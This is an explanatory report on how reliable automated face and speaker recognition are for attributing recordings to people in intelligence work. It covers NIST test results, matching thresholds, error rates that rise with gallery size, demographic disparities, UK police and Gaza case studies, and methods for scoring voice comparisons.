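# Face and voice recognition in intelligence attribution: reliability, and how to weigh machine results against expert judgement

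## Identifying a person by face or voice in intelligence work

Attribution is the judgement that a face or voice in a recording belongs to a named person. Intelligence analysts long made that judgement by eye and ear alone. They now also use face recognition and speaker recognition, which identifies who is speaking rather than what is said. In the mid-1960s, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues built a "man-machine" system in which a person marked landmarks on a photograph and a computer compared 20 distances derived from them. After 2014 developers largely replaced such hand-made measurements with neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, and accuracy rose sharply. People now mostly check the machine's results.

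### The questions analysts ask

Often the analyst starts with a name and must judge whether the person in an image is the one a unit wants to detain or attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2026) cites an official assessment that the US Department of Defense used biometrics between 2008 and 2017 "to capture or kill 1,700 individuals" and to keep 92,000 others off military bases. These figures cover all biometrics, including fingerprints and DNA, so the share that relied on a face or a voice is unknown.

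In other cases, analysts have a face but no name. *Interpol builds huge database and IDs 126 terrorist suspects from face biometrics* (Burt, 2026) describes one such effort by the international police organisation. The US Army's 1st Special Forces Command holds five licences for Clearview AI, a service that searches social media photographs. The contract calls for access to about 50 billion images, and its stated purpose is to identify "high-value targets", according to Biometric Update's *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations*. US Special Operations Command has also asked industry about voice identification, according to the same outlet's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem*.

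Analysts may also have to judge whether a message really comes from a particular leader, as they did with an audio tape attributed to Osama bin Laden in 2002 and as they do now with Iran. Mojtaba Khamenei became Supreme Leader on March 8, 2026, and by late October he had issued only written messages, according to Sakshi Post's *Iran’s Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei “Fully Healthy” and Running the Country*. In August a semi-official news agency released an undated video that appeared to show him in good health. Fact-checkers found that another clip, supposedly of his first public appearance, had been online before the event it was meant to show. An Iranian newspaper said audio was being withheld for fear that foreign agencies could locate him from room acoustics and background noise, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran avoiding release of Mojtaba Khamenei audio fearing he may be located*.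 Speaker recognition cannot be used on written messages. A recording would help, but analysts would still have to check whether it was genuine and when it was made.

### From recording to reported judgement

Face and voice recognition systems follow much the same steps. First, a camera or microphone captures a recording of someone, which may be of good or poor quality. The unknown face or voice taken from that recording is called the probe. The system compares the probe with a gallery, a collection of known faces or voices whose entries usually carry a name or some other lead.

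The next step is detection. For images, the software finds the face, then usually rotates, crops and shrinks it. For sound, it marks the stretches that contain speech, and if several people are talking, a person or program must also mark who spoke when. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public tests of speaker recognition since 1996. In the plan for its 2024 round, NIST (2024) gave systems 10 to 60 seconds of known speech per sample and asked them to find the same speaker in unknown segments of 5 to 60 seconds, some in another language or from another kind of source. Some recordings fail at this stage because the software finds no usable face or speech. It then makes no comparison, which is different from making one and finding no match.

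A neural network next turns the face or voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that the software can compare with other lists. For faces, the network passes the pixels through many layers of weighted sums, each producing a more abstract output than the last. Developers train it on images labelled by identity, from tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, until photographs of the same person yield similar lists and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. The network is supposed to ignore lighting, expression, pose and age. The National Academies give typical input sizes of 112 by 112 to 256 by 256 pixels, too coarse to show pores or single hairs. Human examiners look for such details, so with a sharp photograph they may have evidence that the network lacks.

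The software compares the two embeddings by treating them as points in a space of many dimensions and measuring the distance or angle between them. It reports the result as a similarity score, which by convention is higher for closer pairs. The score is not a probability, and each developer chooses its own scale: 0 to 1 is common, but some systems run from 0 to 19,000 and others from 2 to 3. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person, and a 0.9 from one product may be weaker evidence than a 0.7 from another. Turning a score into a weight of evidence requires calculating a likelihood ratio. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can come from sharp photographs of two different people or from a sharp and a blurred photograph of the same person.

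The system's owner sets a threshold, the score above which the system declares a match. Phones and border gates act on that match directly, but investigators usually switch the threshold off and have the system list the most similar faces in the gallery for a person to review. The list can help even when the right person isn't the top result, as in a search the National Academies describe of a heavily blurred photograph against 12 million police mugshots. All but one or two of the algorithms failed. One ranked the right person 16th, so a reviewer would have had to rule out 15 strangers first. Reviewers may have no training and may be under time pressure.

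The last step is the reported judgement. The analyst combines the comparison with everything else known about the recording, such as where it came from and who had reason to fake it, then tells a commander or minister who the person is and how certain the identification is. Somebody may act on this judgement, which goes beyond the score's description of two embeddings to identify a human being.

### Comparing with one person, or with everyone

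Verification (1:1) compares a probe with one known person, which suits an analyst who already has a name. When the analyst has only a face, identification (1:N) is more suitable because it searches the probe against a gallery of N people.

Verification and identification each have two error rates. In verification, the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. In identification, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to find them. The counts below are invented and describe one system at one threshold, with a gallery of only 50 people.

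| Task | What the tester tries | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (1:1) | 1,000 same-person pairs | 40 rejected | False non-match rate 4% |
| Verification (1:1) | 10,000 different-person pairs | 10 accepted | False match rate 0.1% |
| Identification (1:N) | 1,000 searches for people in the gallery | 40 miss the person | FNIR 4% |
| Identification (1:N) | 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery | 49 return somebody | FPIR 4.9% |

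The rate of false alarms is about 49 times higher in the fourth row than in the second, although the system is the same. A search of 50 people gives a stranger 50 chances to resemble someone, and if each chance is one in a thousand, about one search in twenty will produce a false alarm. With 1,000 people in the gallery, nearly two searches in three would. Large galleries are usable only because good systems have false match rates far below the one in a thousand assumed here. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) calculated in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that, for a gallery of 12 million, keeping false alarms to one search in 400 requires no more than roughly one false match in five billion comparisons.

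An FPIR measures how often the system returns a match for someone who is not in the gallery, but it is easy to misread as the share of matches that are wrong. Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 faces from a crowd through the system in the table, and ten of them belong to people in the gallery. The system will find nine or ten of those people and also return a match for about 49 of the other 990. Roughly five out of six matches are then false, although the FPIR is under 5 per cent. The proportion of false matches depends on how many of the people searched for are in the gallery, and in intelligence work that number may be unknown.

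In investigative mode, the software applies no threshold, so every search returns a list of candidates, whether or not the person is in the gallery. Its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore 100 per cent by design. A name at the top of the list means only that the algorithm gave nobody else in the gallery a higher similarity score.

### Why the threshold trades one error for the other

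Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more genuine ones, and lowering it does the reverse. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) shows this in a system intended for police use. The laboratory searched photographs of 401 volunteers against a gallery of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 2010, 5 per cent of searches for people not in the gallery returned a false match. At 7727, there were no false matches, but 5 per cent of searches for people in the gallery failed to find them. From 3052 to 3981, the system made no errors of either kind.

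The gap between same-person and different-person scores owed a good deal to the photographs, which were in focus and showed the whole face with the eyes open. The laboratory cautions that scores shift with image quality and that operators may need to adjust the threshold. Blur and age lower same-person scores, while twins and lookalikes raise different-person scores. Once the two sets of scores overlap, every threshold produces errors, and the user can only choose which kind to have more of. Testers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. This rate is useful for ranking systems, but users seldom want to operate at that threshold because the two kinds of error are seldom equally serious.

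NIST's plan for its speaker tests has a formula for choosing:

expected cost = (cost of a miss × prior × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − prior) × false alarm rate)

The prior here is the probability, before any comparison, that the speaker is the target. NIST treats both mistakes as equally serious and sets the prior at 1 per cent in one version and 0.5 per cent in another. At 1 per cent, there are 99 comparisons that could produce a false alarm for each one that could produce a miss, so the false alarm rate counts 99 times as much as the miss rate.

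In an invented example, a loose setting misses 4 per cent of targets and raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent of other speakers, while a strict one misses 10 per cent and raises false alarms on 0.01 per cent. Suppose a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, and there are 99 other speakers for every target. On a scale where missing every target scores 1, the loose setting scores 0.04 + 99 × 0.001, or about 0.14, and the strict one scores about 0.11, so the strict setting is better. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might if the target were planning an attack, the loose setting scores about 0.05 and the strict one about 0.10, so the loose setting is better. The choice of setting therefore depends on a judgement about consequences, even when the software is the same. Many owners adopt the vendor's recommended threshold, but that judgement belongs to the people who will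 answer for the decision.

### How intelligence work differs from the border and the courtroom

Most people encounter face recognition at an airport, where nearly all the conditions favour it. The traveller wants the match to succeed, stands still in decent light and can usually try again. The photograph on file follows an international standard. Most people at a registered-traveller gate are enrolled, so the typical error is failing to recognise someone who is, and an official then checks that person manually, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes.

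Forensic examiners who prepare evidence for court get worse images but have more time. They prefer high-resolution photographs, partly because a mole visible in one and absent from the other can clear a suspect. They can follow published guidance on training and method, and they testify in front of an opposing side motivated to find any mistake.

Many of the recordings that intelligence analysts use are covert. The US Department of Defense is exploring ways to identify people in the dark and at distances of around 200 metres, without their knowledge. HDIAC's *Biometric Standoff Detection* (2025), from a US defence information centre, lists picking one face out of a crowd, or one voice out of many, as subjects of active research. In covert footage the subject is not posing, and the camera may be above or behind. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, a criminal case, shows how much these conditions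 matter. Face recognition failed at the time even though government databases held photographs of the bombers. When NIST later repeated the search with newer algorithms, ten of them ranked the right man first from one picture of a bomber. In 2023, all the algorithms still failed on a second picture, which was shadowed, blurred and taken from above.

Some subjects also try to deceive analysts. The Congressional Research Service lists makeup and prosthetics among the ways a terrorist or foreign intelligence officer could avoid recognition. Others may want analysts to recognise someone who is not there, for instance by releasing an old or fabricated recording of a leader. Impostors also try to deceive border systems, but a border officer can ask a traveller to remove a hat, which an analyst with only a recording cannot do.

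Intelligence analysts get little feedback on their identifications. A wrongly stopped traveller complains and a wrongly accused defendant has a lawyer, but an analyst who names a man in a propaganda film may never learn whether the name was right, and so has little chance to correct the habits that lead to mistakes. The action that follows may also be irreversible. While a false match at a border might delay a traveller for an hour, a false match before a strike can kill the wrong person, and a missed match can let the target escape.

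Intelligence agencies publish almost no error rates for face or voice identification. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, the US Congress asked the Director of National Intelligence for a report on how the intelligence community uses face recognition, but the report was to go to the congressional intelligence committees. The Clearview contract specifies accuracy of at least 98 per cent, but a single figure doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false matches. Police forces are more open. The National Physical Laboratory's evaluation for the Home Office is public. Even outside intelligence work, however, *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), a report by the US congressional watchdog GAO, found that laboratory accuracy had improved but gaps remained in understanding real-world performance.

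Outsiders know about the reliability of face and voice recognition mainly from public test programmes, policing and forensic science. Applying this evidence to intelligence work is an inference. Public tests mostly use clearer recordings and more willing subjects than a covert operation can count on, so their figures probably overstate how reliable the systems are when analysts use them in the field.

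## How often automated face recognition is wrong

The best-known public test of face recognition is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen, taken from police custody, visa applications and border crossings. NIST lists the results by developer and version, so an agency can look up its own supplier. The version matters because software bought years ago may perform far worse than the same company's latest entry.

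### Comparing two photographs

With good photographs, the leading algorithms rarely make mistakes. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports that in the October and November 2026 test rounds, the best algorithm wrongly rejected 0.20 per cent of same-person pairs of police mugshots (its false non-match rate), at a threshold that accepted one different-person pair in 100,000. For visa photographs compared with pictures from border crossings, the lowest false non-match rate was 0.14 per cent, at a stricter threshold of one false match in a million. For pairs of border pictures, it was 0.28 per cent.

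Errors were much more common with pictures from self-service kiosks, where travellers may look away from the camera. The best algorithm in that account rejected 3.72 per cent of same-person pairs, about 27 times the rate for visa and border pictures. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) had listed one algorithm at 0.53 per cent on kiosk pictures in September, but the later ranking leaves it out, and the other algorithms were near 4 per cent both times.

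Many algorithms do worse than the leaders. From November 30, 2026, NIST admits new developers to its search test only if they have an algorithm that rejects no more than 2.5 per cent of visa and border pairs. Roughly three in ten of the algorithms with a published result would fail, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

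Old software is a particular risk. In his 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs, and one of them would have scored nearly half of all pairs of different people as high.

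A false match rate also depends on which strangers the tester compares. When an analyst checks a probe image against a named suspect, the analyst has often received that name because somebody noticed a resemblance. Pairs chosen for resemblance will produce false matches more often than the pairs NIST assembles from its files, so their false match rate will be higher than one in a million.

### Searching a gallery

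NIST scores searches in two ways. In investigation mode, which has no score threshold, it measures how high the right person ranks on the list. In identification mode, which NIST also calls "lights out" because people seldom check the results, it counts a miss if the right person's score is below the threshold, even if that person ranked first.

Grother illustrates the difference with a hypothetical search in which the two best candidates score 3.142 and 2.998, and the next scores 1.626. In investigation mode, a reviewer sees two nearly equal candidates and knows that the choice between them is open. In identification mode with a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the first candidate, so the reviewer doesn't see that another scored almost as high.

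Miss rates in the two modes can differ greatly. In 2021, Grother and colleagues searched mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people. The most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1 per cent of searches. When the threshold was set to allow a false alarm in only one search in 1,000, the two best algorithms missed 3 to 5 per cent of the people they should have found, and all the others missed more than 8 per cent. In many of these misses, the algorithm had found the right person but with a score below the threshold. NIST (2019) reported that, for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones.

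Algorithms have improved since then. At the same gallery size and false alarm rate, the latest algorithm from the French company Idemia missed 1.11 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*. (The article also gives a figure of 0.05 per cent for 12 million images and does not explain the difference.) The table shows how the same algorithm performed on different kinds of picture at a looser threshold, with an FPIR of 0.3 per cent. The mugshot figure is for a gallery of 1.6 million.

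| Pictures compared | Share of people missed (FNIR) |
|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshots | 0.05% |
| Visa photograph with border picture | 0.13% |
| Webcam picture with mugshots | 0.55% |
| Border picture with border picture | 1.21% |
| Visa photograph with kiosk picture | 4.74% |
| Side view with mugshots | 7.50% |

The miss rate for side views is 150 times the rate for mugshots. Idemia's algorithm ranked first on mugshots but only 26th on side views, where Fujitsu's ranked first. An agency that works mostly with footage from cameras mounted high or at an angle could choose the wrong product if it relied on the mugshot ranking.

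Misses also become more common as the gallery grows. In the results NIST released on September 4, 2026, also with false alarms held to 0.3 per cent, the median algorithm missed 0.61 per cent of people in a gallery of 640,000, 1.24 per cent at three million, 2.58 per cent at six million and 10.34 per cent at 12 million. These figures come from Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. Even a strong algorithm's miss rate can rise abruptly. One from the Chinese company SenseTime missed about 0.14 per cent at six million and 1.95 per cent at 12 million.

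A larger gallery contains more lookalikes, so the tester must raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 0.3 per cent, and the higher threshold causes more misses. Grother and colleagues also found that some people appear in the gallery under two identities, so a search that finds the second entry counts as a false match even though the face is right. Intelligence galleries probably contain many aliases, so an apparent false match there may deserve a second look.

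Searching a smaller gallery reduces the problem if the analyst has good grounds for narrowing the search. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, compares travellers only with the people it expects to arrive. An analyst might restrict a search to people known to have been in a certain country, but the search will fail if the target is not among them.

NIST is also broadening its search test. It closed the test to new entries at the end of October 2026 and scheduled it to reopen on November 30 with new sets of photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*. The new sets cover more kinds of camera, more variation in image quality and longer gaps in age, so they should be somewhat closer to the pictures analysts work with.

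### When the person is not in the gallery

The false alarms in the earlier example of a 50-person gallery become far more numerous in a gallery of 12 million, even with a much stricter threshold. Suppose a system accepts one different-person pair in a million. If an analyst searches it for somebody who is absent from a gallery of 12 million people, the expected number of false matches is:

12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12

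The chance that at least one stranger reaches the threshold is 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N, where N is the number of people in the gallery. The table applies both formulas to a gallery of 12 million.

| False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 12 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.12 | 11% |
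| 1 in 1 billion | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 4 billion | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that the system compares the probe with each person separately and that every stranger has the same small chance of matching. Grother and colleagues point out that some algorithms search differently and some adjust their scores for gallery size. The calculation still gives a fair idea of how strict a threshold must be. A system safe for checking passports one at a time would produce a dozen wrong names in almost every search of this size.

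If the target is in the gallery, the same search returns about 13 names, and with a decent photograph the right one will probably be at the top. If the target is absent, it returns about 12 names, all of them wrong. The two lists look much the same to the analyst. When the target is absent, the top name is only the closest match among 12 million strangers, but a human reviewer may find it convincing. A larger gallery is more likely to include the target, but if it doesn't, the closest lookalike will resemble him more.

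This situation is common when a system scans crowds for a few wanted people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that compared shoppers with a list of suspects. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the chain's system generated thousands of false matches. In intelligence work, a new recruit to an armed group or an officer under deep cover may not be in any gallery the analyst can search. The analyst needs some reason to think the target is in the gallery before treating the top candidate as a lead.

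### What poor images do

Grother describes face recognition as working within a "capture envelope", the range of conditions it was designed for. The strictest version in the talk allows the head to turn or nod no more than 5 degrees and to tilt no more than 8. Modern algorithms can often work well outside these limits. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten recent algorithms. A full side view from 2014 returned the portrait as a strong first result, as did photographs in shadow and with the head steeply pitched. With the hardest pictures, however, algorithms failed to place the portrait among the first 50 candidates, or only one algorithm listed it, in 15th place. All the pictures were of one man, so the results don't give an error rate.

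Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother reports that both become more frequent when the head is turned to the side. Very low resolution can also cause false matches. In one case, a face of only 32 by 24 pixels produced a high similarity score with a different person. A network can give misleading output when an image is unlike those it was trained on, and this can't be detected from the score. A high score from a tiny or distorted face is therefore less reliable than the same score from a clear portrait. Grother advises keeping poor images out of the algorithm.

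Ageing between photographs is another major source of misses. Grother and colleagues put early photographs of 3.1 million adults into a gallery and searched it with 10.3 million photographs of the same people taken up to 18 years later. Misses rose steadily with the gap, and for every algorithm ageing increased them more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million did. The more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. A search for a man known only from an old student card is therefore likely to return a weak score even if he is in the gallery.

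Face recognition misses more matches when part of the face is covered. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, digitally added medical masks to photographs. The best algorithms then failed to match about 5 per cent of pairs showing the same person, compared with about 0.3 per cent without masks, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on between 20 and 50 per cent. These algorithms predated the pandemic, and developers have since trained their software on masked faces, so current rates are probably lower. However, a scarf combined with sunglasses hides more of the face than a mask does.

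Software that sharpens or enlarges a poor picture cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. AI tools add detail that is typical of other faces, so the enhanced picture may resemble the wrong person more closely than the original did. One of Grother's conditions for a successful search is that nobody has manipulated the image. NIST's search tables cover ordinary photographs, so they provide no error rate for enhanced ones. An analyst who uses an enhanced picture should at least search with the original too, and say in the report which version produced the match.

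### Relatives and lookalikes

Relatives produce false matches even in perfect photographs. Identical twins are the extreme case, but Grother also lists other siblings as a cause of high scores between different people. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2 per cent of American births in 2022. Apple warns that its Face ID phone lock is more likely to make a false match for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

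Armed groups often recruit within families, so an intelligence service's gallery may well contain a photograph of a target's brother or cousin but none of the target. A search for the target could then return the relative with a high score. A better algorithm or a sharper image might not prevent this error, and the analyst would need other evidence, such as where each man was on the day of the recording.

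### Differences between groups

False match rates vary far more between groups of people than miss rates do. In its 2019 study, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by a factor of less than three. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend heavily on photography. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin or sit at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, for instance because the developer trained the network on too few faces from a group, so that it scores two different people from that group as more similar.

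The pattern is consistent across products. In the September 2026 round, Biometric Update found the largest disparities among West Africans for 97 per cent of algorithms, among women for 99 per cent and among people aged 65 or over for 98 per cent. But the size of the gap varied widely. On an index where 0 means equal error rates for all groups, the median algorithm scored 0.62 and the most even one 0.25, so a buyer can reduce the problem by choosing an algorithm with a low score.

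A system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. Grother shows the effect on one algorithm whose threshold should produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 24,000 for two men aged 20 to 35 from Poland, and about one in 1,550 for two men in the same age range from Ghana.

These differences grow in a search. Suppose the man in the probe image is not on a watch list of 100,000 young men, all from his own country. At the rates above, the search would return about four false matches if they were all Polish and about 65 if they were all Ghanaian. Intelligence watch lists often concentrate on one region, sex and age group, so the false match rate a vendor measured on a mixed population may be much lower than the rate on such a list.

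NIST's own search test produced an even larger gap. With one algorithm, for example, searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned a match about 200 times as often as searches for European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. The make-up of the gallery explains little of this. It held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and fewer West African women than either. NIST cautions that the exact ratios apply only to this gallery, which is one more reason to test a system on the gallery it will search.

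### The UK police database

British police use an algorithm from the German company Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, typically with faces from security cameras, phones or social media. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm for the government, which published the results in December 2025. At the setting the police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when the gallery of photographs included that person, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

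That figure leaves out people who were not in the gallery, and for them the laboratory found large differences. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, quotes its false positive identification rates at a lower setting:

| People searched for | Searches that returned a false match (FPIR) |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
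| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At these rates, 1,000 searches for black women who were not in the gallery would return a wrong candidate 99 times. The same number of searches for white people would probably return one wrong candidate or none. The overall figure for black people is misleading, because the rate for women is about 25 times the rate for men.

The police could have reduced the errors by accepting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A loose threshold gives investigators more leads, but it also wrongly matches more people, most of them from the most affected groups. An intelligence agency that lowers its threshold to miss fewer targets makes a similar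 choice, whether or not it has measured who will be wrongly matched.

The Home Office said that trained users and investigating officers must check every result and look for other evidence, and that it had bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. Later evidence on reviewers shows that human checking is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of Britain's data regulator said that nobody had previously told the regulator about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

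### Face recognition in Gaza

Israel's use of face recognition in Gaza is the best-known recent wartime case. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Frenkel's (2024) New York Times article, *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, which relies heavily on anonymous Israeli officers and soldiers.

The best-documented part is the detention of Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet. In November 2023 he was trying to leave Gaza with his family when soldiers at a checkpoint called him out of the crowd, blindfolded him and took him away for questioning. They released him about two days later. Abu Toha says that soldiers beat him and that he had no ties to Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. The Israeli military publicly acknowledged questioning him and said it had acted on intelligence.

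The evidence that face recognition played a role comes from anonymous intelligence officials. They told Frenkel that cameras at the checkpoint had picked out Abu Toha's face and that a program had then found him on a list of wanted people. They said the military used software from the Israeli company Corsight together with Google Photos, a consumer service for sorting pictures. They also said that Corsight's software performed poorly on grainy footage and on hidden or injured faces, and that the system sometimes flagged civilians as wanted Hamas members. These claims are plausible, since NIST's tests found errors under similar conditions, but they are still the recollections of unnamed people.

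Face recognition apparently matched Abu Toha's face to the right person, although commentators often describe his arrest as a misidentification. According to the published account, soldiers called him by his full name. If he had no connection with Hamas, the mistake was putting him on the wanted list. Better face recognition would not have prevented that mistake and could even have made his arrest more likely. An analyst who confirms a face match still has to check who put the name on the list, and on what evidence.

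The National Physical Laboratory has also independently tested a version of Corsight's software for live use by British police. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes the test, which used the same method and data as the laboratory's evaluation of an earlier system. The test cannot provide an error rate for Gaza, where the cameras, the gallery and the consequences of a match are different. Calculating that rate would require the number of people the Israeli system scanned and the number it wrongly flagged, and Frenkel's article gives neither.

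## How often automated voice recognition is wrong

Speaker recognition makes more mistakes than face recognition. NIST's 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation tested both on videos of the same volunteers, and one team's software had an equal error rate of 2.07 per cent on faces and 4.18 per cent on voices (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*). Error rates for voices also vary widely with the recording. One system has reached 0.12 per cent on clips of celebrities, but strong systems get about a quarter of comparisons wrong when the two recordings come from different kinds of programme.

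### How software compares two voices

Once the software has marked the speech in a recording, it cuts that speech into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures each slice's energy at different frequencies. Villalba and colleagues used 80 frequency bands between 20 and 7,600 hertz. A neural network then finds patterns across the slices and combines them into one embedding, a list of 192 numbers in the team's main networks. The team trained its networks on up to 836,000 recordings of 14,903 people. The embedding is the same size whether the recording lasts five seconds or sixty, so its size doesn't show how much speech was used to produce it.

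The simplest way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the embeddings' overall size. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

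Cosine similarity treats every difference between two embeddings alike, whether the speaker or the telephone line caused it. Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA) tries to tell these causes apart. Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, write the model as:

embedding = U × y + x

The variable y represents the speaker and stays the same in all of that person's recordings, while x covers everything that changes between recordings. The matrix U describes the directions in which speakers differ. By training on many recordings of the same people, the software learns how large each part usually is. For a new pair, it calculates how probable the two embeddings would be if they shared one y and if each had its own, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. A difference that telephones often cause therefore counts for less than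 an equally large difference that usually separates speakers.

The choice of scoring method can affect accuracy as much as the choice of network. Using one set of embeddings, Cumani and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 16.24 per cent with plain cosine similarity, and 9.64 per cent when they first kept only the directions that best separate speakers. The rate fell to 7.69 per cent with a method that learns directly from pairs of recordings, combined with further corrections.

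Many systems also apply score normalisation, because some recordings produce high scores with almost everybody. The software compares the recording with a cohort, a set of recordings of other people, and measures how far the score stands out:

normalised score = (score − average cohort score) / standard deviation of cohort scores

Score normalisation helps only if the cohort of comparison speakers resembles the case. Cumani and colleagues found that a common version of the technique raised the error rate from 8.29 to 9.24 per cent, partly because they had too few speakers recorded in matching conditions. Correcting the scores separately for each combination of telephone and video sound lowered the rate to 7.69 per cent. An agency with few recordings from a region could have the same problem.

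A speaker recognition score does not show which features of the two voices produced it. *CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a written report on pitch, voice quality and other measurements alongside its verdict. About 82 per cent of the numbers in the reports matched measurements of the recordings, but the reports showed little tendency to pick out the features that had influenced each verdict. An analyst could therefore read an accurate description of two voices and still not know why the software matched them.

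### Why a voice varies more than a face

Much of the difference between two photographs of a face comes from the light, the angle and the camera, while the bone structure stays the same. A voice has no such fixed form because speakers produce it anew each time by moving the tongue, lips and vocal folds. *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a research review by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a voice as the joint result of the body's physical limits and the speaker's choices about how to communicate.

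People speak differently in different settings. They speak louder and at a different pitch in a noisy room, and articulate more carefully when a listener has trouble understanding. They also sound different when reading a statement aloud than when chatting with a friend. Two recordings rarely contain the same words, so the software has to compare a person's voice across different vowels and consonants.

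A person's voice changes over the years. Yang and colleagues cite a study of Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, in which her vowels shifted substantially towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s. An old interview may therefore be a poor guide to how a leader sounds now.

### NIST's 2024 evaluation

*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams from 26 institutions took part. The test data came from volunteers who lived outside North America and spoke Tunisian Arabic, French and English. They telephoned friends and relatives, filmed themselves talking and supplied close-up photographs of their faces. NIST left out comparisons between men and women, which would have made different speakers too easy to tell apart. It also barred the teams from listening to the recordings, so the results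 describe software working without human help.

Each team entered a version trained only on recordings that NIST specified, and could enter another trained on any data. The table gives the main results of two teams. JHU-MIT came from Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and ABC included universities in Brno, Turin and Madrid.

| Team | Training data | Equal error rate | Cost score |
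|---|---|---|---|
| JHU-MIT | Specified by NIST | 5.96% | 0.574 |
| JHU-MIT | Unrestricted | 3.60% | 0.366 |
| ABC | Specified by NIST | 6.71% | 0.530 |
| ABC | Unrestricted | 4.49% | 0.387 |

The cost score averages two versions of the formula described earlier, one in which false alarms count 99 times as much as misses and one in which they count 199 times as much. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that rejects every recording without analysing it scores 1. The best result in the table is still more than a third of the score for rejecting everything. A hypothetical system that missed 22 per cent of targets and raised false alarms on one in 1,000 other speakers would score about the same as that best result.

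If one recording in 100 came from the target, about four out of five matches would be wrong at the threshold that gives an equal error rate of 3.6 per cent. Systems can also rank differently on equal error rate and on the cost score. Among the versions trained on NIST's specified data, JHU-MIT had the lower equal error rate, but ABC had the lower cost score because it did better at strict thresholds, which count for more in that score.

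Villalba and colleagues also found that a poorly chosen threshold can make a good system useless. When they calibrated their best single network on scores from people it had already adapted to, its weighted error was 1.04, which is worse than rejecting everyone. Calibrating the same network on scores from people it had not adapted to reduced the weighted error to 0.395.

### Telephone sound, languages and other speakers

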